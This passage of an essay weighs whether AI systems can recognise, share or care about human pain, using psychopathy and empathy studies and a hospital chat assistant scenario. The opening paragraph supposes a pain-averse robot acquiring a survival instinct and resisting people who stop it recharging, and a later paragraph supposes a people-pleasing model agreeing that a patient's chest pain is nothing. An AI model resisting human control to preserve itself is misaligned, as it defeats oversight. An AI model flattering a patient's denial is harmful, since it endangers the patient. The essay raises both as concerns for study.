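They also doubt that anyone should build a robot that really suffers, because making one would be like inflicting pain on it. A robot with a drive to reduce its own pain would also have something like a survival instinct, which might turn it against the people who came to it for sympathy. The worry about cruelty arises only if the robot feels something, but the worry about safety remains either way, because a machine that feels nothing could still resist people who kept it from recharging.

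### Recognising distress without being moved

An AI system could judge pain perfectly and do nothing about it, so concern has to be considered separately from understanding. The usual human comparison is with people high in psychopathic traits, who supposedly read others well but do not care. According to *Emotional Empathy and Psychopathy in Offenders* (Domes, Hollerbach and colleagues, 2013), the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared such people's detachment from others' feelings to colour blindness.

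A brain study by Meffert and colleagues, also from 2013, suggests that the detachment is not fixed. Adults with psychopathy watched clips of a hand being hurt, watched them while imagining what the person felt, and went through similar things themselves (*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*). When they only watched, their brain activity overlapped less with their response to their own pain than it did in the comparison group. When they tried to imagine the person's feelings, the difference largely went away. Christian Keysers, one of the researchers, said that psychopathic criminals "have a switch to turn it on and off" and that it seems to be off by default (The Scientist's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*).

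The review calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because the findings come only from brain activity. Overlapping activity does not show that the men cared about the person in the clip. Another study from the same year points the other way. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 imprisoned men with low, medium or high psychopathy scores for *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, subtitled "imagining another in pain does not evoke empathy".

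People with psychopathic traits tend to be somewhat worse at reading others. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 sets of results. Groups high in psychopathy scored lower than comparison groups on affective empathy, or sharing feelings (an effect size of 0.40), and, by less, on cognitive empathy, or understanding them (0.22). A typical member of a high-psychopathy group therefore scored below about 66% of the comparison group on affective empathy and about 59% on cognitive empathy. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) covered only tests of reading other minds, in 42 studies with 7,463 people. Scores had a correlation of −0.13 with psychopathic traits, which accounts for less than 2% of the differences between people. The correlation was about the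 same for reading thoughts as for reading feelings.

Some small studies find no impairment in reading others. Domes and colleagues used questionnaires and tests with 90 male offenders and found that psychopathy scores were unrelated to either kind of empathy. In *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy*, 11 imprisoned psychopaths showed no overall deficit in tasks such as recognising emotions, but several of their brain regions responded less than those of 18 controls. If that result is reliable, these men reached similar answers with less simulation, which fits the inference account.

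The best test of this question measured empathic accuracy. Burghart, Goldsack and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy, physiological synchrony, and psychopathy*, studied 82 people who talked in pairs about good, bad and regretted events in their lives. Afterwards each person watched the video and rated the strength of their own emotions from moment to moment, then their partner's. People with more psychopathic traits judged their partners as accurately as anyone else. But those high in self-centred impulsivity, meaning recklessness and poor self-control, were less likely to have strong feelings at the same moments as their partner (Dolan (2026), in *Psychopathic traits are linked to a lack of physical and emotional connection*). With only 41 pairs, the study could easily have missed a correlation as small as the one Song and colleagues found.

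The term "psychopathic" also covers traits that can have opposite effects. Seara-Cardoso, Viding and colleagues (2015) scanned men from the general population while they looked at photographs of hurt hands and feet (*Neural responses to others' pain vary with psychopathic traits*). Men with more callous traits responded less in brain areas linked to empathy, while impulsive and irresponsible men responded more (Psychonomic Society's *Watching your brain wince*).

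These studies suggest that people can be fairly good at reading distress without being much moved by it, so the ability to recognise suffering does not guarantee concern about it. An AI system's accurate description of a patient's pain is therefore no evidence that the system cares about it.

Psychopathy is a poor analogy, though. A manipulative person has his own goals, and other people's distress may obstruct or serve them. A model that feels nothing has no such reason to exploit anyone, and its response to a patient's pain depends mainly on how its developers trained it, so its failures may look quite different. A model that learned to please might accept a frightened man's claim that his chest pain is nothing, because he plainly wants it to agree.

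Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014) distinguish responding to someone's state spontaneously from responding when told to, and in their *Reply* to a letter they note that something similar may hold in autism. Language models show a parallel worth following up, since they do much better when asked about a feeling than when they have to bring it up themselves. The causes surely differ, but a tester who only asks direct questions would miss the problem in both cases.

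Researchers can also test concern by what people do. Mayer (2018), in *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders*, had violent offenders and matched controls play a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with another. The offenders showed no systematic impairment on measures of empathy, but they gave less than the controls. Both groups gave substantially more after watching films meant to arouse empathy. A comparable test of an AI assistant would check whether it calls a nurse, and whether it still does so when the patient says not to bother. Passing would show that the assistant reliably acts for the patient. Stewart would say that it could still drop the habit, and only tests in many different situations could make that less likely.

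### Whether an AI can share a feeling

Anat Perry, in a 2023 article that Tagesson and Stenseke quote and answer, argues that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy. People like an AI's sympathetic reply until they learn that an AI wrote it. Perry gives two reasons. First, this knowledge "demolishes any potential for sensing that one's pain or joy is genuinely being shared". Second, human empathy is precious because it is tiring and limited, so offering it shows that the other person matters. An AI makes no such effort for anyone, so its attention doesn't show that any particular person matters to it.

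Tagesson and Stenseke deny that the value of an AI's empathy depends on what the recipient thinks of it. A child may not believe that her parent understands her, and people who distrust psychologists may miss out on therapy that would help them, but neither the parent's care nor the therapy is worthless. Recipients' attitudes can also change. In an experiment by Pataranutaporn and others, people who were told that an AI had a caring motive found it more empathetic than people who were told that it had a manipulative motive or no motive.

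The example of the parent works because the parent really does care and the child is mistaken. With an AI, the dispute is about whether it cares at all. The experiment supports the argument even less, since it changed only what people had heard about the AI. If a one-sentence introduction can make a system seem more caring, then seeming to care is weak evidence that it does.

Tagesson and Stenseke answer Perry's point about effort by arguing that empathy does not have to feel scarce to be genuine. In one study, people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and were more likely to hug a member of another group. Tagesson and Stenseke doubt that the people who were hugged would have valued the hug less if they had known what prompted it. That is probably right, but the person giving the hug still spent time she could have given to someone else, and Perry counts time as part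 of the effort, along with emotion.

They also suggest that future systems could be tuned to one person and make that person "more important than any other". The account by Fabes and colleagues makes this doubtful for present systems, because one user's companion usually differs from another's only in its stored text. The same model could be telling thousands of people at once that each of them matters most.

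How much it matters whether an AI system feels anything depends on what someone wants from the exchange. A patient who needs a nurse to know how bad his pain is loses little if the system that passes on the estimate feels nothing, but a widow who wants somebody to be sad with her has good reason to care whether a person wrote her condolence letter, even if it is beautifully written.

### Rating the pain of a man who plays it down

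Suppose a man messages a hospital's chat assistant. He fell off his bicycle an hour ago, his left wrist is an odd shape, and he can't turn a key with it. He adds that it is "a bit sore". The assistant has to give the nurse a pain rating from 0 to 10.

If the assistant is like Danziger's patients, it should do well here, because broken wrists are common and thousands of people have described them. It should do worse if the man had caught his wrist in an unusual machine. Some of the patients may have underestimated others' pain because they judged by their own painless bodies, which an assistant without a body cannot do. People who feel little pain may make the same mistake. A small study linked psychopathic traits to feeling less pain from electric shocks and, through that, to less empathy for pain (PsyPost's *People with psychopathic traits feel less pain and assume others do too*).

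The research on blindness suggests that the assistant would know the right principles but misjudge how large their effects are. Blind people knew that distance makes things harder to see, but gave it less weight than sighted people did. Similarly, the assistant may know that an injury sometimes hurts less in the first hour than it will later, without knowing how much to allow for this.

The flat wording creates the kind of problem that autistic patients face with nurses who expect them to wince. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people with a wrist like this write that it is "a bit sore". Seventy of them usually say what they feel, and their pain averages 4. The other 30 always play things down, and their pain averages 8. The best single guess for all of them is 5.2, which is 1.2 points too high for the first group and 2.8 too low for the second. A nurse who had broken her own wrist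 would not do much better, because she still would not know which group the man belonged to. She would have a better chance if she could see him holding his arm against his chest. Fabes and colleagues argue that text carries a lot of emotional information in its word choice, hedging and punctuation, but a man who plays things down leaves those cues out.

So the assistant should ask him for a number and pass it on. If he says three, he may be playing that down too, so it could ask whether he can hold the phone in that hand. It should also tell the nurse about the shape of the wrist, which needs treatment whatever the rating.

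Suppose the man also mentions that he uses a wheelchair when he is not on his hand-powered bicycle. Research on disability predicts that an outsider will think about the wheelchair and forget the rest of his life. An assistant might ask about his legs and overlook that he needs both wrists to push himself home. Someone who uses a wheelchair would probably have thought of that first, but the assistant could also find it in what wheelchair users have written, or ask him how he will manage.

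The psychopathy studies make no prediction about the rating. They are a reminder to check whether the assistant does anything with it.

A hospital could test which of these comparisons fits by having several hundred patients rate their own pain and checking where the assistant's estimates were wrong. If its errors were larger for more unusual injuries, it would have too little testimony, like Danziger's patients. If they depended on how patients expressed themselves, it would have trouble reading the cues, and more knowledge of injuries would not fix that.

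### Whether people and AI misread each other

If Milton's account extends to people and AI systems, each side should misread the other. There is some evidence that models misread people. For example, they tend to describe blind people as outsiders do. Fabes and colleagues describe how people misread AI systems. An AI companion that sends a good-morning message seems to have been thinking of the user, but a timer outside the model triggered the message. A companion that mentions last week's argument seems to remember it, but the system has only given the model a note to process.

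Fabes and colleagues are most concerned that people mistakenly believe the relationship has changed the AI as it has changed them. Suppose a user opens a second conversation with a companion that has the same name and character but none of the shared history. Fabes and colleagues predict that the companion will feel like someone else, although the model is the same. They have not tested this, and they acknowledge that hardly anyone has directly studied how users think about such changes.

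These errors probably don't amount to a double empathy problem, which requires each side to have a point of view. Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that ChatGPT has none. On the standard accounts, empathising means sharing or grasping another's feelings, values, needs or beliefs, and Currie thinks ChatGPT has nothing of the relevant kind. She leaves open whether chatbots can understand people. If she is right, a user who feels sorry for a chatbot is attributing a point of view to something that has none, rather than misreading one.

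Part of her case is weak. As further evidence that ChatGPT does not act out of love or compassion, she cites its report that it cannot. But she also says that it lacks beliefs about what would be good for anyone "even if it reports that it does". A model's reports about itself depend heavily on its training, so they are poor evidence in either direction. Developers could train a later model to report that it was suffering, or not to, without changing anything else about it.

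Researchers could test how well people read autistic narrators because the narrators had rated their own feelings. Nobody has a comparable standard for a language model, and this is the main obstacle to finding out whether the misreading goes both ways. If models do have states, people may be wrong about them in ways that no current test would reveal.

People and chatbots also get to know each other differently than two people do. Among the pairs that Burghart and colleagues studied, friends and partners judged each other's feelings more accurately than strangers did. A person who uses a chatbot for a year can learn where it tends to go wrong, while the chatbot has at most a longer file of notes about her. She may be able to correct errors in the notes if the app lets her see them.
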